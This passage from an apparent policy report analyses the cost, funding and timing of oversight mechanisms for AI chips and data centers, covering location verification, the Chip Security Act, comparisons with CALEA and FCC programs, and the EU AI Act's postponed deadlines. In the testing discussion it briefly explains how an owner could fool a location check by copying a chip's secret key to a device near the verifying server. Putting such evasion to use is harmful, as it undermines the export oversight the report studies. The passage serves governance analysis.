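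But a provider's records do not cover work that a customer does elsewhere, including in its own data center. A regulator that wanted to see all of a customer's work would have to combine records from several providers and check them independently, and no published estimate seems to include the cost of doing that.

The most developed method for checking a chip's location uses a server at a known place to send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year,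 for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year. The lower figure may assume that existing servers could be used. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out.

In March 2026, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of advanced AI chips to adopt security mechanisms such as audits or location trackers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would spend $12 million on it from 2026 to 2031, mostly on ten additional employees. This figure covers only the government's costs, not the exporters'.

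CBO did not estimate the cost of the security mechanisms to chipmakers. Exporters already need a license that the government is free to refuse, so the law on unfunded mandates does not treat a new license condition as a mandate. CBO did count as a mandate the requirement that unlicensed companies answer requests for information, and expected that to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a costly private mandate. Its 1994 estimate for CALEA had a similar gap. A June 2026 amendment on the House Rules Committee (2026) website would order a study of the cost of chip security mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them.

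Oversight functions built into chips are the hardest to price. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the US think tank IFP, proposes a publicly backed research program of about $30 million over three years. The money would pay for a prototype and open specifications, which chipmakers would then have to turn into products.

One component looks inexpensive. Ansari describes a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, but the chipmaker would also have to design, test and protect them. Another design puts a separate processor between the chip and the outside world, and Ansari found no published work on how much this would slow the chip down. The slowdown could matter more than the processor's price. If monitoring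 slowed $10 billion worth of chips by 1 percent, about $100 million worth of computing power would be lost, over three times the budget of the research program.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that updates to drivers or firmware, the software that controls a device at a basic level, could provide some hardware-based checks without new chips by using security features already present. Adding those checks to equipment already in use might cost little, but adding the others could mean replacing expensive equipment.

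### Five ways to divide the bill

CALEA used or considered all five of the arrangements below. The entries are inferences from its record.

| Arrangement | Who controls the cost | Who can stall | Who gains against competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money for the installed base | The paying agency if it has good cost data, otherwise the supplier | Owners of exempt machines, and a legislature that delays the money | Established providers with many exempt machines |
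| Providers pay for new equipment | Providers | Chipmakers and standards groups | Large providers, which can spread fixed costs |
| Public purchase from chipmakers | Chipmakers, unless the agency can compare offers | Chipmakers, and providers that leave the function switched off | Chipmakers with contracts, and their customers |
| Charges to customers | Providers, if customers can go elsewhere | Whoever must create the charge, if the duty waits for it | Companies that the charge does not reach |
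| Hardship test | The regulator | Applicants, if filing suspends the duty | Companies that win relief |

**Public money for equipment already installed** is the easiest arrangement to defend as fair, because it compensates companies for a rule that did not exist when they bought their machines. But CALEA also exempted unreimbursed older equipment, which encouraged carriers to wait. A legislature could offer payment and still set a date when the duty applies, whether or not a provider has been paid. Providers would then bear the risk of a funding shortfall, which the FBI bore under CALEA.

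The cutoff date would affect the cost more than it did for telephones. IFP expects the data centers built over the next few years to contain most future AI hardware. If so, each year of delay in setting a cutoff would add many machines to those installed before it. But an early cutoff would put newcomers at a disadvantage, as the wireless associations complained in 1998.

**Making providers pay for new equipment** gives them a reason to look for the cheapest solution, which may also be the weakest, as Jerry Berman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in 1994. A provider also cannot install a function that its chipmaker does not sell. Telephone carriers faced a similar problem in 1998. An AI rule could avoid this by also placing the duty on chipmakers.

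**A public purchase from chipmakers** would follow the model of the FBI's right-to-use licenses and reach many providers through a few contracts. But the agency might be as unable to judge the price as the FBI was. Some of the largest cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips. In their case, the government would be buying the function from the same company that had to install it, with no outside sale to compare the price with.

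The FBI often paid for functions that nobody turned on. An agency could avoid this by paying per chip, after an inspector has seen the function working. Or it could pay to develop the function and publish the design, as IFP proposes, so that any chipmaker could use it without a license. The agency would then know what the development cost, but each chipmaker would still have to fit the design into its own products.

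**Charges to customers** could be higher prices set by each provider or a uniform levy. The amounts might be tiny. A levy that covered the upper IAPS estimate of $12.5 million a year and applied to one million chips would be $12.50 per chip per year, or about a seventh of a cent per hour of use.

The FCC rejected a similar surcharge for CALEA, partly because it feared carriers would not keep their costs down. Paying each provider a fixed amount would reduce that problem. A levy on rented computing would also favor companies that train models on their own machines. A levy on chips would treat renters and owners alike, but it would not reach foreign data centers whose chips the government could not tax.

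**A hardship test** protects companies that a general rule would hurt badly. An automatic exemption for small providers would avoid the paperwork that made CALEA's hardship test so hard to use. How much the exemption would weaken oversight depends on the capability. A small provider cannot host a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips, so exempting it from reporting such runs would make little difference. But if small providers didn't have to identify their customers, anyone trying to hide could use them, especially since customers can split their work among providers.

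### How two other mandates worked out

Two other federal programs for telephone networks help test these inferences. One paid companies in full to replace old equipment. The other first promised cost recovery, then withdrew the promise.

In the first, the FCC reimburses carriers for removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which the government considers a security risk. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the agency accepted as reasonable $4.98 billion in cost estimates from carriers, but Congress had provided $1.9 billion, or 38 percent. The $3.08 billion shortfall lasted until December 2024, when Congress let the FCC borrow the rest. *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the shortfall led to reduced payments and repeated delays.

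The FCC distributed the first of the new money on May 8, 2025, and gave carriers with two million or fewer customers one year to finish. A week before the deadline, it gave 26 companies more time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026), and it gave extensions to four more in June. By mid-June 2026, these carriers had certified the work complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 percent.

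Lack of money therefore explains only part of the delay. In the latest progress reports, 35 percent of recipients described trouble getting replacement equipment, 15 percent labor shortages, 15 percent bad weather, and 11 percent problems with permits or access to sites. The carriers reported these causes themselves, and they could get an extension only if the cause was beyond their control. The FCC did reject two extension requests that it found inadequately supported.

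The program checked prices better than CALEA did. The FCC published a catalog of price ranges for typical equipment and work, and its reviewers compare each claim with the catalog and the invoices. By late May 2026, they had received 57,743 claims and approved $1.49 billion. The FCC classifies less than 0.1% of payments as improper. That is weak evidence that prices were low, because a payment can follow the rules and still be higher than necessary. The FBI had no such catalog under CALEA, and an agency paying for new chip functions would not have one either until several companies were selling those functions.

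The FCC also gave priority to smaller carriers when money was short. It initially denied applications from Level 3, a large network company, and later gave the company what was left of the borrowed money, which covered about 30 percent of Level 3's approved estimates. A program for AI could also reserve public money for small providers, but its total cost would still depend on how many qualified.

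The comparison is limited because carriers in this program had to replace whole pieces of equipment, often at remote sites, while some oversight capabilities would need only new software. But the program supports two of the inferences from CALEA, that authorizing less than the full cost delays work on old equipment and that full payment alone does not produce quick results.

The second program concerns emergency calls from mobile phones. In 1996 the FCC ordered wireless carriers to send emergency call centers the caller's number and the location of the cell site that received the call. This first phase was to start on April 1, 1998, and a second phase, starting in October 2001, would require a more precise location. A carrier had to comply only if a call center asked for the information and could use it, and only if there was a mechanism for recovering the cost of the service.

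The second condition caused trouble because states and localities had to work out the funding, and carriers disagreed with them about it. In 1999 the FCC found that the first phase was "virtually nonexistent" and that the cost-recovery rule was a significant impediment, so it removed the guarantee for carriers. The FCC's *Fifth Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2000) upheld the decision on the grounds that wireless carriers could raise prices to recover their costs, since the government did not regulate their rates. States could still create funds for carriers, but carriers could no longer wait for those funds.

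Small rural carriers objected, as they later would under CALEA. One of them, Corr Wireless, calculated that equipment for the second phase would double its investment in each cell site without adding revenue. It asked the FCC to require states to pool the costs. The FCC replied that Corr had priced only a network-based solution, and that one based in customers' phones would require few changes to cell sites. Corr answered that suitable phones were not yet available. The FCC pointed to a relaxed schedule and to evidence that some manufacturers might be ready.

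This is the closest match to old switches under CALEA, where the right to wait for payment also coincided with inactive equipment. It is useful evidence that a payment condition can stall a mandate even when companies can set their own prices. But the FCC was defending its own decision in the 2000 order, and the new rule had been in force for only seven months, so the order does not establish how much faster carriers moved once the guarantee ended.

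The FCC kept the part of the original condition that excused a carrier from providing the service until there was a way to fund the call center's own costs, because location data is useless to a center that cannot receive it. CALEA had no such rule, so police had to find the money for their own receiving equipment. For AI, the equivalent expense is the staff and systems of the agency that receives reports and location data, such as the ten employees in CBO's estimate. The government would pay that expense under any of the five arrangements.

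### Where the comparison with telephones is weak

CALEA covered thousands of carriers, most of them small. In 2024, the Commerce Department said that four large providers dominate the cloud computing market. An agency could negotiate with all four in the time the FBI needed to identify the carriers that CALEA covered. Negotiating with fewer companies may not be easier, however. The FBI approached four large telephone companies and reached agreements with only two. With so few cloud providers, a single refusal would leave a large share of the computing power uncovered.

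The largest AI companies are also far richer relative to the likely cost. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported more than $300 billion in capital spending for 2025, much of it for AI data centers. CALEA's entire $500 million, unadjusted for inflation, is less than 0.2 percent of that, and the cost of IFP's research program would be 0.01 percent. These companies could pay for any capability with a published cost estimate without a noticeable effect on their finances.

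This weakens the case for reimbursing them and also means that reimbursement would give the government little influence over them. A company spending tens of billions of dollars a year would not change its plans for a few million. It would care more about a rule that delayed its chips, slowed them down or deterred its customers, and reimbursing the direct cost of compliance would not make up for those losses.

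Some telephone companies needed a regulator's permission to raise rates, but cloud companies set their own prices, so the FCC's reasoning about emergency calls applies to them. However, a provider that had sold its computing power in advance at a fixed price would have to absorb the cost of oversight capabilities until the contract ended.

CALEA had no real equivalent of AI data centers' foreign customers, who can rent computing power outside the United States. A household in Ohio could not buy local telephone service from another country to avoid the cost of wiretap software. Transformer reports that Nvidia worries about losing overseas customers' trust, and that the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "burdensome". If customers left, the lost sales could far exceed the cost of the servers and software.

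Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that loss, and the companies predicting it have an interest in defeating the bill. Transformer also describes Chinese competitors such as Huawei as far behind in quality and scale, so many customers may have no equally good alternative. The risk is probably greater for capabilities that seem to give a foreign government control over a customer's machines than for a routine identity check.

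The comparison with telephones is much closer for small cloud firms. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a trade group's response to the Commerce proposal, describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized. Much of the cost of an identification program is fixed, because a company has to write the program, update it and certify it however few customers it has. At Commerce's upper average of $93,000, a company with $2 million in annual revenue would spend almost 5 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend about 0.0002 percent.

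Commerce proposed letting a provider adopt another company's identification program, much as the FCC let carriers hire an outside firm to handle wiretaps. This would save a small company some of the design work, but the company would still have to check its own customers. Commerce did not know how many small companies resold cloud computing, so it could not estimate how many would face this burden.

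### The case for and against public payment

The argument for public payment is that an oversight capability that prevents a serious misuse of AI mostly protects people other than the provider and its customers. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore spend too little on it. IFP makes this argument about functions built into chips, comparing them to cybersecurity, which companies also tend to underinvest in. It concludes that the market will not develop the technology in time.

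This is a good reason to require the capability or fund its development, but a weaker reason to reimburse every company that installs it. Governments often require companies to pay for safety measures that protect other people, particularly when the companies create the danger. Companies may also benefit from the capabilities themselves. IFP expects the same hardware to help AI developers protect their models from theft and prove claims to customers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chipmakers could gain if monitoring let them sell products for restricted uses. Companies that expect these benefits might build part of the capability without public money, although they would have little reason to make it useful to a regulator.

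The other main argument for government funding is that officials have little reason to ask for less of a capability they do not pay for, as Berman argued about wiretaps in 1994. The same concern applies to AI because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* acknowledges, careless use of these mechanisms could expand government surveillance. An agency paying from a fixed budget would have to decide whether it needed a record of every large job or only of the largest training runs.

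CALEA gives this argument mixed support. Carriers' fees limited demand when police paid them from their own budgets, but the compliance fund had no such effect on the FBI. The fund could be spent only on CALEA, so the Bureau had little to gain by leaving it unspent. An FCC ruling, rather than a lack of money, shortened the FBI's punch list.

One argument against public payment is that it came with delays, both under CALEA and in the Huawei and ZTE program. The government also has to check claims, and the FCC's reviewers have handled more than 57,000 of them. If a capability costs a large provider less than its annual office cleaning, processing the claim could cost more than the capability itself. Taxpayers would also be subsidizing some of the richest companies in the world.

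Each argument is stronger for some expenses than for others. Research on chip functions benefits every chipmaker and may not happen without public money. Keeping usage records is an ordinary business cost for companies that already do it. Small firms have a claim to financial help that large firms don't have, and a fixed payment would be simpler for them than a hardship petition.

An agency could also face some budget limit without reimbursing any equipment if it had to pay a fee for each special inquiry beyond routine reports. The fee would have to be low enough not to discourage justified inquiries, since carriers' fees may have discouraged justified wiretaps.

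## How quickly oversight capabilities could reach AI data centers

Even a company that can easily afford an oversight capability can't adopt it until someone has specified what it must do and built a working version. For AI data centers, specifying and building a capability could take from about three months to almost eight years, depending mainly on whether it needs better records, new software or new chips.

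### From a written rule to a working function

The table splits the wait into six stages and gives an estimate in months for each. The totals assume that the stages happen one after another, except that the government can write the rule for new chips while researchers are still working on the design.

| Stage | Records | Software or firmware on existing chips | New chip designs |
|---|---|---|---|
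| Specify the requirement | 0–12 | 7–12 | 12–24, during the research |
| Agree a standard | 0 | 0 if each chipmaker may use its own method, otherwise 31–41 | 36, together with a prototype |
| Develop | 1–2 | 0–24 | 18–36 |
| Test | 1 | 3–6 | 6–12 |
| Install | 0–1 | 1–6 | 3–6 for the first machines |
| Activate and train staff | 1 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Total | 3–17 | 12–51 without a formal standard | 64–93 |

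The figures for testing, installing and training are assumptions, because no government appears to have taken any of these capabilities through all six stages. Recent rules and proposals give some basis for the other figures.

Records are the quickest capability to provide because they need no change to the machines. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule on renting out advanced chips abroad, and it took effect three days later. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that overseas data centers now need a US license to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centers already over the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to comply. To do so, they must know who their customers are and how much computing power each one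 uses, so the government evidently thought three months was enough time to find out.

That may be realistic, since providers already hold much of this information. Nvidia now asks neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power, for lists of their customers before it allocates chips to them. But the February date has not arrived, so it is not yet known how many data centers will meet it. The government can also take far longer to specify a requirement than companies take to meet it. The customer identification rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 is still not final almost three years later.

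The main US example for software is the Chip Security Act. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give Commerce 210 days to report which mechanisms it plans to propose and one year to finish the rule. Nvidia might need no extra time for development because it already has a location tool. A chipmaker starting from scratch could need the 18 to 24 months that telephone switch makers took to write wiretap software, although AI coding tools should shorten that considerably.

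Testing would have to include people who try to cheat. For example, a chip's owner could try to pass a location check by copying the chip's secret key to a device near the server and having that device respond instead. Testers would also have to measure how often network congestion makes a chip seem too far away when it is where its owner says it is. Some data centers have no internet connection, so their chips could not respond and somebody would have to inspect them.

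Waiting for a formal standard could more than double the time. The telephone industry took 31 months to write its wiretap standard, and Europe's standards bodies took 41 months to publish their first one for the EU's AI Act. A location check is a narrower subject than either, so a standard for it might take less time. A law could also avoid the wait by accepting any method that works, but this would make one chipmaker's results harder to compare with another's.

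New chip designs would take the longest. IFP's proposed research program would take three years. Chipmakers would then have to fit the design into a product, make samples, correct the faults and start mass production. The table is based on an assumption that these steps would take another 18 to 36 months. Nvidia brings out a new generation of data-center chips about once a year but settles each design well in advance, so a function that isn't ready in time for one generation has to wait for the next. The work could go faster if chipmakers began before the research ended or built on security features they already use. It could also take longer if testers found an easy way to bypass the prototype.

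### What chipmakers and researchers said about readiness

Shortly before the Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. A year later, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cited the demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

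The Semiconductor Industry Association disagreed. Its president, John Neuffer, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and called the features complex, costly and unproven (SIA, 2026).

Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster says it took a different position in private. In an MIT Technology Review interview, summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, so the claim depends on the memory of one of the bill's cosponsors.

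Nvidia's own conduct soon provided better evidence. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia had introduced the software the previous December as a way for customers to monitor their chips. The software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

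Nvidia's location-verification software covers more than 100,000 chips, but the company gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Those chips are a small fraction of the millions of data-center chips Nvidia has sold. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A check that precise can usually distinguish Malaysia from China, but it cannot show which of two neighboring data centers holds a chip.

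The two sides were also partly talking about different things. The H100 demonstration used software on a chip already on sale, while the association objected to mechanisms on the chip itself. Under Huizenga's June 2026 text, Commerce could accept on-site audits, attestations from trusted companies or signals to a trusted server. The bill would not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. Some of these options are probably feasible, since companies already conduct audits and sign attestations.

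People still have reason to disagree about how well a location check would work on millions of chips when some owners want to defeat it. A demonstration on a cooperative company's machines cannot settle that question, and neither can results from the first 100,000 chips if their owners installed the software by choice. These points apply to location checks, not to functions that would measure training runs from inside new chips, which are still being researched.

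### How fast growth shrinks the exempt share

Old switches still dominated landline networks more than a decade after CALEA's cutoff. If a law exempted existing AI chips in the same way, those chips would lose their importance much sooner, because companies are adding computing power quickly.

Suppose that total installed computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and that compliant chips first ship $L$ years after the cutoff. Call the total at the cutoff 1. When the first compliant chips ship, the total has grown to $g^L$, and none of it has the capability. After $t$ years the total is $g^t$. If every chip added after year $L$ complies, then for any $t$ of at least $L$:

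$$\text{exempt share} \le \frac{g^L}{g^t} = g^{L-t}$$

The true share will be lower if owners have retired some of the old chips. "Exempt" includes chips that companies bought after the cutoff but before a compliant model existed, since the government would have to exempt those or extend their deadline too.

If computing power triples each year and compliant chips take two years to arrive, at most $3^{-2}$, or 11 percent, of it is exempt four years after the cutoff. In a network that grows by 5 percent a year, the figure is $1.05^{-2}$, or 91 percent. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. The table shows how much depends on whether that continues, again with a two-year wait:

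| Yearly growth factor | Exempt after 3 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 1% |

If computing power triples each year, most of the exempt computing power is added after the cutoff. For every unit in place at the cutoff, companies add another 8 exempt units in the next two years, so 9 of the 81 units in year four are exempt. Moving the cutoff by a few months would matter little unless compliant chips also arrived sooner. The wait could also encourage companies to buy chips sooner if they expected compliant ones to be slower or less private.

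The formula is optimistic in assuming that every later chip complies. If a share $c$ of later additions complies, the share of all computing power without the capability is:

$$g^{L-t} + (1-c)\left(1-g^{L-t}\right)$$

If 90 percent of new chips complied ($c$ = 0.9), the 11 percent would become 20 percent. If only half complied, it would be 56 percent. Compliance could be that low, since only about half of newer landline switches had CALEA software installed nine years after the cutoff. Smuggled chips and chips from countries with no such rule would also count as noncompliant additions.

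A small exempt share can still be a lot of computing power, particularly if owners pool it for one large project. If the largest AI project in the world always used 2 percent of all computing power (an invented figure), an exempt share of 11 percent could accommodate five projects of that size. With threefold growth and a two-year wait, the exempt share would not fall to 2 percent until about five and a half years after the cutoff. Owners would have trouble combining chips of different ages in different buildings, but at an 11 percent share, one such project would need fewer than a fifth of the exempt chips.

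Applying today's growth rate to capabilities that need new chip designs is also risky. On the fastest schedule in the first table, those chips would ship after a little more than five years. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world would have almost 600 times as much AI computing power by then, which would take an enormous amount of electricity and money even with more efficient chips. Growth will probably slow before that, and old chips would then keep a larger share of computing power for longer.

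Software can avoid much of this problem because updates can reach machines already in use, as long as owners install them and the hardware supports them. Record-keeping avoids it entirely, since a provider can report work on a five-year-old chip as easily as on a new one.

### The US bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act's deadlines have grown longer since its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares that version with the one the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The table also includes Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, which would put the Act into the annual defense bill.

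| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, after a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "may", within two years of the assessment | Commerce "may", within two years of the assessment |

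Early revisions to the Chip Security Act added most of the extra time for the first mechanisms. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline for companies to start reporting problems from 180 days to one year. By the end of August, a version published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) also allowed a year for location checks.

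Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience, assumes that pressure from the chip industry caused the delays. That would fit the industry's public opposition, but Rehman offers no direct evidence. The delays also give Commerce time to consult companies and outside experts, study the costs and report to Congress, all of which the June version requires before Commerce proposes a rule.

The new steps make the schedule tight. If the June text became law on December 31, 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the proposed rule in late September. Commerce would then have 95 days to collect comments and publish a final rule, and the requirement would have to be in place by that same deadline in December 2027. Chipmakers would get no separate period for installation, so they would have to start before seeing the final rule.

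The amendment makes up for this by requiring less. Commerce would require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law. This avoids the problem of 1998, when telephone companies had to provide a capability that nobody sold, but it also means the first requirement could not depend on a better technique invented during the year. The March version applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June version applies it only as far as is consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's report, so cautious recommendations could weaken the rule before it is proposed.

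Stronger mechanisms could be much further away. Commerce would finish its first assessment by the end of 2028 and could take until the end of 2030 to require anything. It would repeat the assessment each year through 2031, so a requirement based on the last one might not arrive until 2033. These dates are upper limits, and Rehman argues that people should press Commerce to act well before them.

The Act would not require new mechanisms for much of the installed base, because its requirement applies only when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data center would not need one if it stayed there, although Commerce could still verify its location and ask companies for information about it. The requirement does not cover chips inside the United States. Commerce could also waive the requirement if it decided, among other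 things, that the mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. The House committee had approved it 42–0 on March 26, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed to attach the Act and two other bills to the defense package. The negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so its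 deadlines may differ from those in the June amendment.

### The EU's postponement

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, had a similar problem with unfinished standards. The Act contains little about data centers, but its requirements for high-risk systems are a recent example of what happens when a legal deadline arrives before the technical documents that companies need.

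| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into products with their own EU safety rules | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

A company that follows a "harmonised standard", one the EU has officially recognized, is presumed to comply with the law, much as under CALEA's safe harbor. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organizations to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that they missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. By then the first duties for high-risk systems would already have applied for two months, and the other standards were still unfinished.

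EU legislators therefore postponed the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research dates the law's adoption to May 29, 2026, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) places the Parliament's vote in June. Either way, it was only weeks before the original August date that companies learned for certain they had more time. Companies that had prepared on schedule had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had waited lost nothing.

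The official reasons for the delay included the missing standards and the fact that member countries had not finished setting up the bodies that would supervise the rules. Raposo thinks the real problem is that the rules demand too much of high-risk systems, and concludes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If that is right, finished standards will make the duties clearer in December 2027 but no easier to meet.

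The same law treated general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, differently. Their developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, as planned, although by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for them. It directed companies to a Code of Practice instead, and its power to fine them began a year after the duties did. Following the code does not create the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, but it gave companies a way to approach their duties in the meantime. An unfinished standard therefore does not have to delay a deadline if the government can offer a temporary substitute. The timetable does not show how well developers complied in that first year.

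### Three ways to set a deadline

A single fixed deadline gives companies, suppliers and regulators the same target, as the FCC intended when it set a 2007 deadline for broadband. It works badly if no usable product exists by then, because the government must punish companies for missing a deadline they could not have met, accept systems that barely work, or postpone the deadline. Companies that expect a postponement have little reason to hurry, and the EU has now given them another reason to expect one.

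A legislature can reduce this risk by setting deadlines only for capabilities that already exist, roughly as the Chip Security Act does with its first requirement. It can also accept an interim method, as the EU did for general-purpose models. Both approaches make deadlines easier to meet by requiring less, so they suit customer records and simple location checks better than functions nobody has built yet.

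Tying the compliance deadline to a finished standard keeps companies from having to buy equipment twice, but it also lets the industry groups that write standards control when the deadline falls. If a law enacted on January 1, 2027 required compliance six months after a formal standard was finished, and the standard took 31 to 41 months, the deadline would fall between February and December 2030. If AI computing power tripled every year, the world would have about 30 times as much by February 2030 as when the law was enacted.

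A deadline that depends on standards being ready usually also needs a latest possible date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. Legislators dropped the condition and made the latest dates fixed deadlines. A latest date limits the delay, but if the standard is late, it becomes an ordinary fixed deadline with the same weaknesses. A latest date is more useful if the regulator can also write its own technical rules when the standards bodies fail to produce them. The AI Act gives the Commission that power, although legislators chose to postpone the duties.

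Staged dates would give each capability its own deadline. This fits the estimates best, because one date cannot suit both records that take a few months and chips that take more than five years. For a law enacted on January 1, 2027, the first table implies these ranges:

- **Customer and usage records:** April 2027 to June 2028.
- **Software on existing chips:** January 2028 to April 2031, if chipmakers can use their own methods.
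- **Functions in new chip designs:** May 2032 to October 2034.

US legislators have already proposed phasing in controls on chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that postpones more invasive mechanisms, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study and a review of the first mechanisms. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The June 2026 amendment would not direct Commerce to require any such "kill switch", but according to Newsroom America, Foster plans a separate bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips.

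If requirements are introduced in stages, the later stages may never come. Once the easy capabilities are in place, lawmakers can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies can argue that anything more is unnecessary. The change from "shall" to "may" in the Chip Security Act shows how easily a second stage can become optional. Each year of delay also increases the number of chips without the stronger function.

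Dropping the stages would delay the collection of customer records until new chips were ready, leaving the government with neither in the meantime. A better remedy is to set a date for each stage in the original law. The stronger mechanism would become mandatory on that date unless Commerce published evidence that it did not work or cost too much. Under the June amendment, by contrast, Commerce could complete every assessment on time and still require nothing beyond the first mechanisms.
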